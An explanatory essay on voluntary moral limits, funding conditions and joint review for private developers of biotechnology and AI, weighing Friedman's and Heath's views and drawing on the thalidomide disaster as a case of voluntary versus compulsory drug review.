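# Voluntary moral limits and joint review for private developers of powerful technologies, compared with restriction after a disaster

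## What is being asked of private developers?

In industry self-regulation, companies set rules for themselves, and sometimes enforce them, without being legally required to. Drug makers, biotechnology firms, chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have all tried forms of it, often when their technology was advancing faster than legislators could respond or after an accident had alarmed the public. Supporters value it because the people who write the rules understand the technology and can revise the rules quickly. Critics reply that the same people profit from keeping the rules weak. The main alternative is law, which a government can pass based on a forecast of harm or after serious harm has convinced people that a law is needed.

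The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, can enforce its safety guidelines on researchers it funds, but it can only encourage privately funded companies to follow them. The guidelines (NIH, 2024) cover research with recombinant and synthetic DNA, which is genetic material that people have spliced together or built chemically. If an NIH-funded researcher at an American university inserts a gene into a disease-causing bacterium without the required committee review, NIH can suspend or end the grant. It can also cut off money for other such research at the university, or require NIH approval in advance for every such project there. If a company runs the same experiment with its investors' money and takes nothing from NIH, the agency has no grant to withdraw. Anyone who wants the company to hold back has to persuade it or find a law that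 applies.

### Three separate requests

Persuasion can aim at quite different things, and public argument often runs them together.

The mildest request is that developers take part in standing ethical discussion, through a lasting body or series of meetings where they and outsiders discuss what to build and what to leave unbuilt. The demanding part is making it last, because a standing body has to outlive changes of management and of market. The 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists debated the risks of gene splicing, was over in days. Discussion mainly takes up the time of senior scientists and managers. It can also weaken secrecy a little, since a pointed question about an unannounced product may tell rivals that the product exists. Each company chooses whether to act on what it hears, so it can attend for years without delaying or ruling out a product.

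A moral limit requires more of a developer, who undertakes not to do something the law allows, or not to do it until a stated condition holds. A conditional limit delays the work, for longer if the condition is harder to satisfy. An outright limit means giving up any products that depend on the forbidden work, which can include medical products. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, prohibits federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that could do serious damage to society by making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, among other outcomes. A footnote acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and that this benefit should be weighed. The policy leaves room for essential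 medical products, but a company that adopted the same limit would still give up some routes to a product that a rival could take. A limit takes little time and requires almost no disclosure, so outsiders have trouble telling whether the company keeps it.

In joint review, a body that several developers have agreed to use examines a product or project before release or while it is in use. This is the most intrusive of these requests, because reviewers have to see the product or project itself. NIH's guidelines are good evidence of how much this bothers companies. One part applies only to organizations that comply voluntarily, and most of it is about protecting secrets. A company may mark information as proprietary, and NIH will then consult the company before releasing any of it under freedom-of-information law. A company may also send NIH its records for an advance ruling on whether they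 would become public, and take them back afterwards. NIH also lets these companies' employees help approve projects in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they have not worked on the project and do not expect to. A stricter conflict-of-interest rule still applies to committee members from outside the company. These concessions probably make companies more willing to accept review, but they clearly weaken it.

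Review also takes time. Under the 2026 federal policy, researchers who propose borderline experiments must first write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. An independent body then has a target of 90 calendar days to make its recommendation, or 30 for urgent cases. A university group can usually tolerate a three-month wait, but a company in a close race might lose its whole lead. Whether a company must give up any products depends on whether the reviewers can refuse permission or only give advice, which announcements tend to leave vague.

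A company can grant any of these requests without the others. It can join a discussion without accepting a limit, keep a limit that nobody reviews, or submit to review without promising to act on the findings. People may therefore mistake a company's agreement to discuss a limit for acceptance of one.

### From a promise to a statute

A limit or a review can be based on anything from a single company's promise to a law. The arrangements differ in who writes the rule, who checks that developers follow it, and what happens when a developer breaks it.

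| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's promise | The company | The company, or nobody | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Voluntary code for an industry | Several companies, often through a trade association | Each company reports on itself | Criticism from the other members |
| Code with sanctions | The industry body | The industry body or an external auditor | Expulsion, publicity, a fine or higher insurance premiums |
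| Co-regulation | The industry body, under a public authority's supervision | The industry body, with the authority watching | Industry sanctions, then action by the authority |
| Statute | The legislature, with details from an agency | Government inspectors, or auditors that the law requires | Fines, loss of a license, prosecution |

A voluntary code is a set of written rules that companies adopt without being legally required to. A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes on a company for breaking a rule. An external auditor is an outside organization that checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work. In co-regulation, an industry body sets or applies the rules, but a public authority supervises it and can step in. Real cases often fall between these categories. For example, the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 involves a government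 but has no basis in statute.

The first three arrangements bind only the companies that agreed to them. A free rider, a company that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself, can stay out. Binding free riders requires a statute, or co-regulation backed by one.

Much the same safety measure can be voluntary, a condition of public funding, or required by law. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A company may do this voluntarily. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order that President Trump signed on May 5, 2025, directed federal agencies that fund life-science research to make sure that buyers of synthetic DNA used suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. A supplier that ignored the framework would lose publicly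 funded business but break no law. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make screening a legal requirement. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require screening of orders and customers, regardless of who was buying.

### How a grant binds researchers, and where it stops

The DNA example depends on a funding condition, which does not fit neatly into the table because it is compulsory for those who take the money and optional for everyone else. The institution accepts the rules as a term of the grant, a local committee applies them to each project, and the funder can stop paying if the institution breaks them.

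Much of the funding condition's force comes from its breadth. Florida Atlantic University tells its researchers in *Federal Regulations* that a single NIH-supported project with recombinant DNA brings every such project at the institution under the guidelines, whoever pays for it. NIH counts any public or private entity as an institution, so a biotechnology firm that accepts an NIH grant for such work takes on the same obligations as a university. Under a narrower provision, if an institution develops a recombinant product with NIH funds and later sponsors or joins a trial of it in people, the guidelines cover the trial.

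Under the 2026 policy on high-risk research, an institution that breaks the rules may immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue to recover money it paid on the basis of false statements.

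Funders can also halt research without waiting for a legislature to vote, and long before they have defined exactly what to forbid. Two days after the May 2025 order, NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Elliott (2025) reports that on June 18 NIH gave funded institutions until June 30 to review their entire portfolios for such projects. The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government took more than fourteen months to issue one. Even then, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, suspect projects stayed on hold while the agency worked out its own requirements, so the burden of the delay fell on researchers.

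The federal conditions on human-subject research apply to individual studies, whereas NIH's biosafety condition applies to the whole institution. The regulations, which the eCFR publishes as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) and researchers call the Common Rule, cover studies that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that runs federally supported studies must give a written assurance that it will comply. An institutional review board, a committee that examines studies on behalf of the people taking part, must approve each study that is not exempt, and the institution must certify that approval before the work begins. In guidance not yet updated for a new assurance form of March 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that American institutions may voluntarily extend coverage to privately funded studies. The terms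 in HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* do commit an institution to a statement of ethical principles for all its research on people, but this constrains the institution much less than review by a board that can refuse a study.

The Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, applies its human-subject rules to the trials it regulates, even when a drug company pays for them itself. No equivalent general licensing power exists for laboratory biology. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2025 that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governed laboratory safety and security. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays. Federal biosafety policy generally did not cover privately funded research beyond that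 list.

The 2025 executive order directly addressed this gap. It gave the White House science office 180 days, until the start of November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research conducted without federal funding. Where the government lacked the power to do this, officials were to draft a legislative proposal by the same deadline. The policy that followed in July 2026 did not close the gap. Its drafters noted that stopping all such research by American entities would require further action by Congress, and they left privately funded work for an interagency working group to explore.

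The 2026 policy's effect on privately funded research depends on whether the institution doing the research receives federal funds. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must look for dangerous gain-of-function research that others are paying for and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the funding prohibition does not cover that work. An institution with no federal funds is only strongly encouraged to set up equivalent oversight, and warned that failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal grants or contracts. That warning could matter to a company that hopes to sell to the government, but it means little to one that doesn't. The prohibition also excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved.

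NIH is meanwhile trying to broaden its DNA guidelines. The draft replacement, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, and would apply to the work of any institution that receives any NIH funding. Companies without NIH funding would still only be encouraged to comply. Nearly fifty years after issuing the first version of the guidelines, NIH is asking the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. The draft would also require institutions to post all their incident reports on a public website, according to a summary of the changes by NIH (2026). This is reasonable to require of grant holders, but it may make voluntary compliance harder to encourage, because companies without grants would be choosing to publicize their accidents.

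### Voluntary limits, early law and late law

Where funding conditions do not apply, a society can rely on voluntary limits, pass a law before serious harm occurs, or wait. Waiting usually leads to restriction after a disaster, meaning a new law, a ban or the withdrawal of permission in response to serious harm. Each option should be judged by both the harm it prevents and the benefits it gives up, including useful products that arrive late or never.

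Voluntary limits will probably sacrifice the fewest benefits, because companies tend to choose limits they can afford. For the same reason, they may prevent little harm. Laws passed before a disaster also bind companies that would otherwise benefit from others' restraint without limiting themselves, but legislators have to rely on forecasts and may forbid something harmless or miss the real danger. After a disaster, legislators know far more about what went wrong and have public support, as they did after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children. An assessment of waiting should count the harm to those children, as well as the loss of any useful work that a frightened legislature bans along with the dangerous kind.

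These quantities are hard to measure evenly. Investigators can count a disaster's victims, but accidents that precautions prevented and medicines that nobody developed leave no record. Waiting for a disaster before restricting a technology also assumes, as the other courses do not, that the first disaster will be small enough to recover from and that a law can still work afterwards. This assumption is reasonable for a drug that regulators can pull from pharmacies, but much less so for an engineered pathogen already spreading from person to person.

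## Should companies accept moral limits beyond what the law requires?

The simplest reason to ask companies to accept the limits that already bind grant holders is that a modified pathogen is equally dangerous whether it escapes from a company's laboratory or a university's. The argument has two premises that are hard to reject: people owe others care in proportion to the risk they create for them, and the source of an experiment's funding does not change its risk.

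Governments attach some conditions to research grants for safety, and others because many taxpayers object to paying for the work. In 2001, the United States restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research mainly because of moral objections to destroying embryos, not because the cells endangered anyone. A company whose work is equally risky has reason to match the safety conditions, but if it is spending its investors' money, equal risk gives it no reason to match a restriction like the one on stem cells. Equal risk also does not show that the safety rules for universities are sensible, and a rule that is too strict for a university is too strict for a company doing the same work.

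Developers also tend to learn of dangers before anyone else. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) uses the Collingridge dilemma, set out in 1980, to explain why this matters. A government can control a technology most easily while it is new, which is also when the government knows least about its harms. A company that sees worrying test results can act during this early period by warning others or holding the product back. This argument is stronger for dangers that show up in testing than for effects that appear only after millions of people use a product. Chesterman recalls that a British Royal Commission of 1906 took dust to be the chief risk of motor cars, and the manufacturers of the time probably didn't foresee climate change either.

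Another argument is that, in fairness, a company that keeps the profits from a risky project while strangers bear much of the risk owes those strangers precautions. Liability law should make companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a project has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, and the uninsured company running it is worth $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. The company can lose only its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million a year, and other people bear the remaining $99 million. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will spend far too little on safety, even if the law makes the company fully liable.

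Some people also argue that rules binding only public researchers push dangerous work into private laboratories. The evidence for this is thin. Chesterman notes that American stem cell researchers fell behind their foreign counterparts after the 2001 restrictions, and that fear of driving research elsewhere may be one reason no major government has banned work on general AI. Both points concern movement between countries rather than from public to private laboratories. If work does move from universities to companies, records of where scientists take jobs and who files patents should show it.

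### Friedman's case for leaving limits to law and custom

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument against such limits in a *New York Times* essay, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Friedman regarded this as taxation by an unelected executive, who decides whom to tax, how much to take and how to spend it without the checks that a constitution places on a government. The executive probably also lacks the knowledge to do this well, since expertise in running a company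 does not include expertise in social problems such as inflation.

The argument that executives lack the relevant knowledge is weak when the danger comes from the company's own product. An executive at a DNA manufacturer may know little about inflation but ought to know what the firm's DNA can do.

Friedman also left more room for moral limits than he is known for. In his view, owners may found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and its managers should then serve that purpose. Sole proprietors may give up profit freely because the money is their own. He also accepted spending that pays for itself in goodwill, although he disliked hearing executives call it social responsibility.

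The exception for owners with other purposes may cover some important developers. A reader commenting on *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a former employee of that AI company, pointed out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no legal duty to make a profit at the expense of its mission. Investors who knew this when they bought their shares have little basis for complaining that the company's moral limits unexpectedly reduce their returns.

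"Ethical custom" leaves much more room for moral limits, but Friedman did not explain in the essay what it includes. On a generous reading by Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, managers must first meet whatever duties they already have, just as a lawyer may not dump toxins in the ocean to keep a client out of jail. Friedman's executive might then have to refuse a dangerous project that the law allows. Brennan objects that the theory includes no account of those prior duties.

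### Heath on profits from unpriced harm

The philosopher Joseph Heath tried to supply one in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He starts from the reason for letting companies pursue profit. Under ideal conditions, competition among self-interested buyers and sellers leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Those conditions include full information, no market power and no externalities, which are costs to outsiders that the price leaves out. If any of these conditions fails, the outcome may no longer be efficient, which economists call a market failure.

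Legislators can correct some market failures, but Heath expects others to remain because law is too imprecise to correct them all. His theory is that companies should then behave as though the market were working properly. As Endörfer and Larue (2022) summarize it in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, companies should minimize harm to outsiders, reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, and compete only on price and quality. Brennan likens these duties to sportsmanship, which lets players try hard to win, but not by tactics that defeat the point of the game.

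This largely answers Friedman's point about taxation. Suppose a factory saves money by dumping toxic waste in a river. If it spent more on cleaner disposal than law and custom require, Friedman would treat the extra spending as a tax on shareholders. In Heath's view, shareholders have no claim to the money saved by dumping, because the factory saved it by shifting costs onto people downstream. The same reasoning applies to the $99 million of expected damage in the example above. A company that spends money to reduce that risk is covering one of its own costs, so calling the spending a tax is misleading. Whether shareholders have a right to profits made by endangering strangers is a question of values, and Heath's position seems stronger.

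Friedman's practical worry still applies, since Heath concedes that competition would quickly eliminate any company that followed all these rules alone. Heath replies that this may excuse a company for breaking them but does not make it right. Brennan objects with the example of lobbying for favorable regulations. If every rival already does this and the one honest company faces bankruptcy, he argues, joining in looks more like self-defense than cheating, and he cannot see how Heath's theory handles such a case. How often restraint actually puts a company out of business is a factual question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between industries.

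Endörfer and Larue raise different problems. A factory that wanted to follow Heath exactly would have to know the efficient amount of pollution, but without a working market for pollution, nobody knows what it is. It may not be zero, since people downstream might prefer cheaper goods and a slightly dirtier river. Competition can also ruin people without any market failure. In their example, fashion shifts from red apples to blue ones, and a red-apple grower with no savings starves. Heath's rules permit this. They would presumably also permit a company to sell AI that puts people out of work, as long as the harm came only through prices and wages.

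The amendment that Endörfer and Larue propose is more useful here than the original theory. It would forbid companies to discriminate or to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A company considering an experiment on a dangerous pathogen can apply the rule about harm without calculating what level of outbreak risk is economically efficient. That rule does not support limits based on moral objection alone. Someone who wants companies to stay out of embryo research needs another argument unless embryos count as victims, which is the point in dispute.

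### Who is entitled to set the limit?

Even a well-founded limit raises the question of who has the authority to set it. Some of Friedman's opponents thought social problems were too urgent to wait for legislation. Friedman answered that they had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get their way by undemocratic means. Wong makes a milder version of this argument about AI in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*. Lawmaking is slow partly because legislators have to hear many points of view and answer to voters. Companies that write their own rules can skip this, and they also get to decide what words like "fair" and "responsible" mean. Wong grants that doctors and lawyers regulate themselves effectively in many countries, but still wants democratic oversight of AI.

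One reply is that a company needs no mandate to hold back, since nobody votes on the release of a dangerous product either, and a release usually imposes more on other people than a refusal would. This reply works well for one company among several, because customers can go elsewhere. Friedman excused sole proprietors on similar grounds, saying that they rarely have monopoly power and so place little burden on anyone else. The reply is much weaker when all the leading developers adopt the same limit, because nobody can then buy the product and the limit is in effect a law made by the companies. People who want shared limits therefore have more reason than defenders of individual conscience to give outsiders or a public authority a say in those limits.

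In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the objection that companies are not elected. Small Wars Journal recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Claude, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and kept refusing after President Trump told federal agencies to phase out its products and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Although it was opposing an elected government, the company defended its restrictions as necessary to protect "democratic values," according to Daily Nous' *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands* (2026). One can think that a supplier should defer to an elected government on military matters, or that mass surveillance undermines the democracy that gives the government its authority. More evidence would do little to settle this, because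 the two sides differ over what democracy requires.

### Delay, and disagreement about where limits belong

Restraint can also harm people. If a company holds back an effective medicine for a year, patients go without it. Chesterman discusses this problem in relation to the precautionary principle, under which people should take precautions against a serious but uncertain danger or abandon the activity. In its strictest form the principle is self-defeating, since precautions can do harm too. Chesterman adds that people often invoke it where they could compare risks instead. The failure rate of driverless cars may be uncertain, but everyone understands what a crash is, and investigators can compare the cars with human drivers. If the cars prove safer, delaying their use will mean more deaths on the road.

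Much of this dispute is factual. Trials and accident records can show, at least afterwards, how much good a delayed product would have done. People who agree on those figures can still disagree about who should bear the risk. A patient can choose to take an experimental drug, while a laboratory's neighbors have not agreed to live with its pathogens. The benefit lost through delay is therefore a strong objection to limits on products whose risks fall on willing users, but a weaker objection to limits on work that endangers everybody.

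Disagreement about limits is easy to miss because published principles look so alike. Chesterman finds that virtually all the AI principles written since 2018 cover the same six themes, including safety, privacy and human control. None seems controversial, and several mostly restate existing law. People begin to disagree when they have to apply them. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, gives the example of surveillance in an article for *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy et al., 2021). People who oppose surveillance because it stifles individuality might accept forms of it that help users pursue worthwhile goals. People who worry about harm would look for safeguards against discrimination, and people who find covert watching disrespectful might want a complete ban, though all three groups could sign the same statement in favor of privacy.

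Companies sometimes resist specific moral limits. According to an account that Bietti cites, the European Commission's expert group on AI spent months discussing "red lines" that the technology should not cross, but corporate members then insisted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appear in the group's document.

No amount of evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Chesterman observes that opponents of autonomous weapons refuse to weigh costs and benefits when a machine would decide to kill. They would object even if the machines followed the laws of war better than soldiers do. Such disagreements are a good reason to keep shared limits few and narrow, but they don't rule them out, because developers who cannot agree about privacy may still agree not to make a pathogen more contagious.

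### Ethics washing and the case for taking part

Critics of the technology industry use the term "ethics washing" for ethical talk that helps companies avoid binding rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses it for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint." In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard speakers at ethics events present ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. Green also quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and came to see talk of "ethical AI" as part of an effort to avoid enforceable restrictions.

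Friedman thought that executives often used talk of social responsibility to hide self-interest. He and these critics have little else in common, but both would rather leave such rules to politics than to executives.

Bietti argues that in-house ethics work usually does little good, because the company pays for it, restricts its scope and makes the final decision. For example, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of an internal ethics review. Bietti also thinks that moral inquiry loses much of its worth when the people doing it cannot question what their employer wants. For instance, an ethicist may be allowed to recommend correcting a biased facial recognition system but not to ask whether the police should have one. Even useful work can mislead the public into thinking that the company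 has resolved a controversy.

Bietti warns against "ethics bashing," the habit of dismissing moral argument because companies misuse it. Even the claim that companies should face binding law is a moral argument. Bietti welcomes self-regulation where a public agency would probably be ineffective and company rules could bring real improvements, but considers most corporate ethics a façade.

By 2026 much of the argument was about philosophers who work for AI companies. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, makes the accusation in the title. Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sees "a big risk of ethics-washing" in such jobs, according to a magazine article excerpted by the blogger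 Kottke. But in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) denies that ethicists must always oppose AI. Harcourt thinks blaming the technology lets people overlook that its faults are their own, as producers and consumers. Northeastern University is more enthusiastic in *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*. It believes that philosophers who understand AI can guide how models develop, and it trains graduate students to do so.

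Philosophers who take part often say that they can still make a difference, and that someone else would do the job worse. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, answer that this reasoning could lead a person to do even the most gruesome things. They want academics to agree on what to refuse, so that each knows the others will refuse it too. One of their examples, based on a real case, shows how little a lone refusal can achieve. A law professor declined to advise a surveillance project on ethics and explained why. She later discovered that the project had won its funding with her name on the application as ethics adviser.

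Their answer to the insiders seems too quick, because some insiders may well make a difference. Outsiders can look for products that a company delayed, changed or dropped on ethical advice, to its own disadvantage, and for cases where managers overruled that advice. The testimony so far is mixed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes powerful institutions abandoning their ethical promises under pressure, while a reader replied that Anthropic had kept its promises. But some people think it is wrong to lend their name to a harmful company whatever they achieve there, so evidence of improvements is unlikely to change their minds.

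## What does the thalidomide episode show about voluntary and compulsory review?

Around 1960, three governments treated thalidomide, then a new drug, differently, and the results are good evidence of what review before sale can achieve. West Germany and Britain let companies decide for themselves whether a drug was safe enough to sell. The United States made them submit evidence of safety to a public agency first. From 1964 to 1971, Britain tried voluntary joint review, in which competing drug companies submitted new products to an expert committee that had no legal power to stop their sale.

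### How thalidomide reached patients

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide, a sedative, in the 1950s. Its researchers reported in 1956 that mice survived doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, an established sedative, killed half the mice. They proposed thalidomide as a sleeping pill without the suicide risk of other sleeping pills. But the drug dissolves poorly in water, and according to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide*, the mice survived because they absorbed so little of it. The researchers never measured how much reached the animals' blood. A companion report on 300 patients had no placebo group and did not state how long treatment lasted.

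George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, warned in print that poor absorption might explain the drug's apparent safety. Some months later, he found that a finely ground form in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just started selling such a preparation as a sedative suitable for children.

Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in November 1957 and advertised it as completely harmless. By the end of the decade companies were selling it in 46 countries, as Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and some doctors were recommending it for morning sickness.

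Grünenthal heard about nerve damage long before most doctors did. From April 1959, pharmacists and physicians told its representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. When the neurologist Voss asked that October whether Contergan might be poisoning nerves, the company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice." Its representatives later tried to persuade another neurologist, Frenkel, to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients. Frenkel refused, but the paper did not come out until May 1961. By the end of that month doctors had linked the drug to at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal moved to have it supplied only on prescription.

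The birth defects took longer to explain. Many of the children had phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. It had been so rare that a Munich gynecologist who saw a case in 1959 could find no earlier one in the German literature. Investigators later found that the first injured child was born in December 1956, before the drug's launch. The child's father worked for Grünenthal and had received sample tablets for his wife.

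In August 1961 the pediatrician Weicker had details of 20 affected children and found Contergan mentioned in five of the cases. He stopped suspecting the drug because he believed, wrongly, that many Americans were taking it without any such defects appearing. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations in May and June 1961, found that all three mothers had taken thalidomide, and persuaded his hospital to stop using it on June 13. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, but his report did not reach London until November 21. By then the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz had written to Grünenthal with his own evidence. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November and Distillers on December 2.

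More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with injuries from thalidomide, about 450 of them in the United Kingdom, according to Fitzgerald (1998), in *The Regulation of Medicinal Products*. That estimate excludes adults with nerve damage. In both West Germany and Australia, the doctors who first suspected the drug had reported mainly to the companies selling it, which had the most to lose if they accepted the reports.

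### What American law prevented, and what it let through

Since 1925, British law had required a license to manufacture vaccines and similar products, whose purity chemists could not test. A parliamentary committee had earlier proposed much wider controls, including a body that could prohibit the sale of a proprietary remedy, but its report went to the printers on August 4, 1914, the day Britain declared war on Germany. Manufacturers could therefore sell most new drugs "however inadequately tested, however dangerous," as Kenneth Robinson, the opposition's health spokesman, put it in 1963.

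American law was stricter because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before marketing it.

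The FDA reviewed drugs with few staff and a short deadline. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that the agency had 60 days to object to an application, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. Officials could delay an application by writing that it was incomplete and listing what was missing. If there was reason for concern, somebody always checked on the fifty-ninth day that a letter had gone out. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers for this work, several part-time.

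Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined them in August 1960. Thalidomide was one of her first two applications, and her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The American company Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell the drug, and Kelsey suspects the drug's success in Europe had made the firm careless. The FDA's chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the translated studies. Its pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey objected to the evidence from patients. It consisted of reports from about 30 doctors, and most of the reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

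Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not told her. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then asked about use in pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to print warnings on the label and complained that it was missing the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best. Merrell still had not satisfied the FDA on November 30, 1961, when it reported that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug.

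Compulsory review kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States, but the reviewers did not discover the danger. Kelsey admits that her objections were largely theoretical and that the news from Germany surprised her. The law helped by putting the burden of proof on the company, so missing evidence was enough reason to delay approval. During those fourteen months, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the harm because their patients were taking the drug. Without that evidence, Merrell might eventually have won approval with a warning about pregnancy on the label. Helen Taussig, the American heart specialist who went to Germany to investigate the defects, was convinced that the American system would have let the drug through.

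The law also barely regulated drugs that companies handed out for testing. Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 pregnant women. The distribution was mostly marketing, and Merrell told many of the doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA had the names of only 30 or 40 investigators and assumed that these were all the doctors involved.

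That assumption made the recall dangerously slow. Merrell warned a limited group of investigators in December 1961 but did not write to everyone who had received the drug until the following February or March. The FDA obtained the full list in late April 1962. American women could have kept taking the tablets for months after West German pharmacies stopped selling them. Kelsey counts ten cases of phocomelia from the trial supplies and seven or more among children whose mothers obtained the drug abroad. Tantibanchachai attributes 17 deformed infants to the trials alone, but that figure appears to combine Kelsey's two groups.

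### Would tests on pregnant animals have shown the harm?

Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before giving it to patients, and the suppliers later argued that such tests were not normal at the time. Botting counters with meprobamate, a sedative that its developer described in 1954. Researchers fed rats the drug for months, mated them in the twelfth week, and examined the young. Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, agrees that some manufacturers tested drugs on pregnant animals, but points out that this was entirely voluntary. The two historians differ less than their tone suggests. A careful company could have run such a test in 1956, but no rule or settled custom required it.

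Medical opinion gave companies little reason to test drugs for harm to the fetus. Mid-century medical students learned that the placenta protected the fetus from any poison too weak to kill the mother. Contrary evidence had existed for decades, including an 1896 demonstration that morphine passed from a pregnant cat to its fetus. Anderson explains that doctors discounted such findings because results varied between species and the drugs rarely seemed to do permanent damage.

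Whether the tests would have revealed the danger is more controversial. In April 1962, five months after the withdrawal, Somers reported that pregnant rabbits given thalidomide gave birth to young with shortened front legs. Botting concludes that better animal testing would have prevented the disaster. Anderson thinks that even researchers who suspected a problem would probably have missed it with the methods of the time, since scientists developed the standard tests for birth defects only after 1961.

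Thalidomide test results depend heavily on the choice of animal. Pregnant rats and mice, which laboratories usually used, do not bear malformed pups after taking the drug, according to Developmental Biology Online's *Thalidomide as a Teratogen*. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Taylor told the House of Lords much the same in 1964. Botting disputes this, saying that some experiments did produce deformed rats, although more often the fetuses died in the womb and the mother's body reabsorbed them, leaving a smaller litter. He blames many of the negative results on poor technique. Rats eat deformed pups unless the researcher delivers them by cesarean section, and thalidomide breaks down quickly in some of the solutions laboratories used.

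Botting was writing to rebut campaigners against animal experiments, and most of his evidence comes from researchers who already knew what they were looking for. A company testing the drug on rats in 1956 might have noticed some small litters and thought little of it. If it had also used rabbits, it would probably have seen the deformed limbs. But British industry guidelines did not recommend testing on both rodents and rabbits until 1964, in response to thalidomide. A test like the one on meprobamate would have given Grünenthal some chance of finding the harm, though probably not a very good one.

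A legal duty to submit evidence would not have closed this gap unless the reviewers knew what to ask for. Kelsey recalls requesting case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy. In the 1966 magazine article *Living with Drugs*, Wilson goes further and argues that no control system of the time was likely to have stopped thalidomide, because nobody was thinking about drugs and fetal abnormalities. That is wrong about the FDA, whose pediatricians were already worried about medicines that had harmed newborns and about hormones, given to prevent miscarriage, that had masculinized some baby girls.

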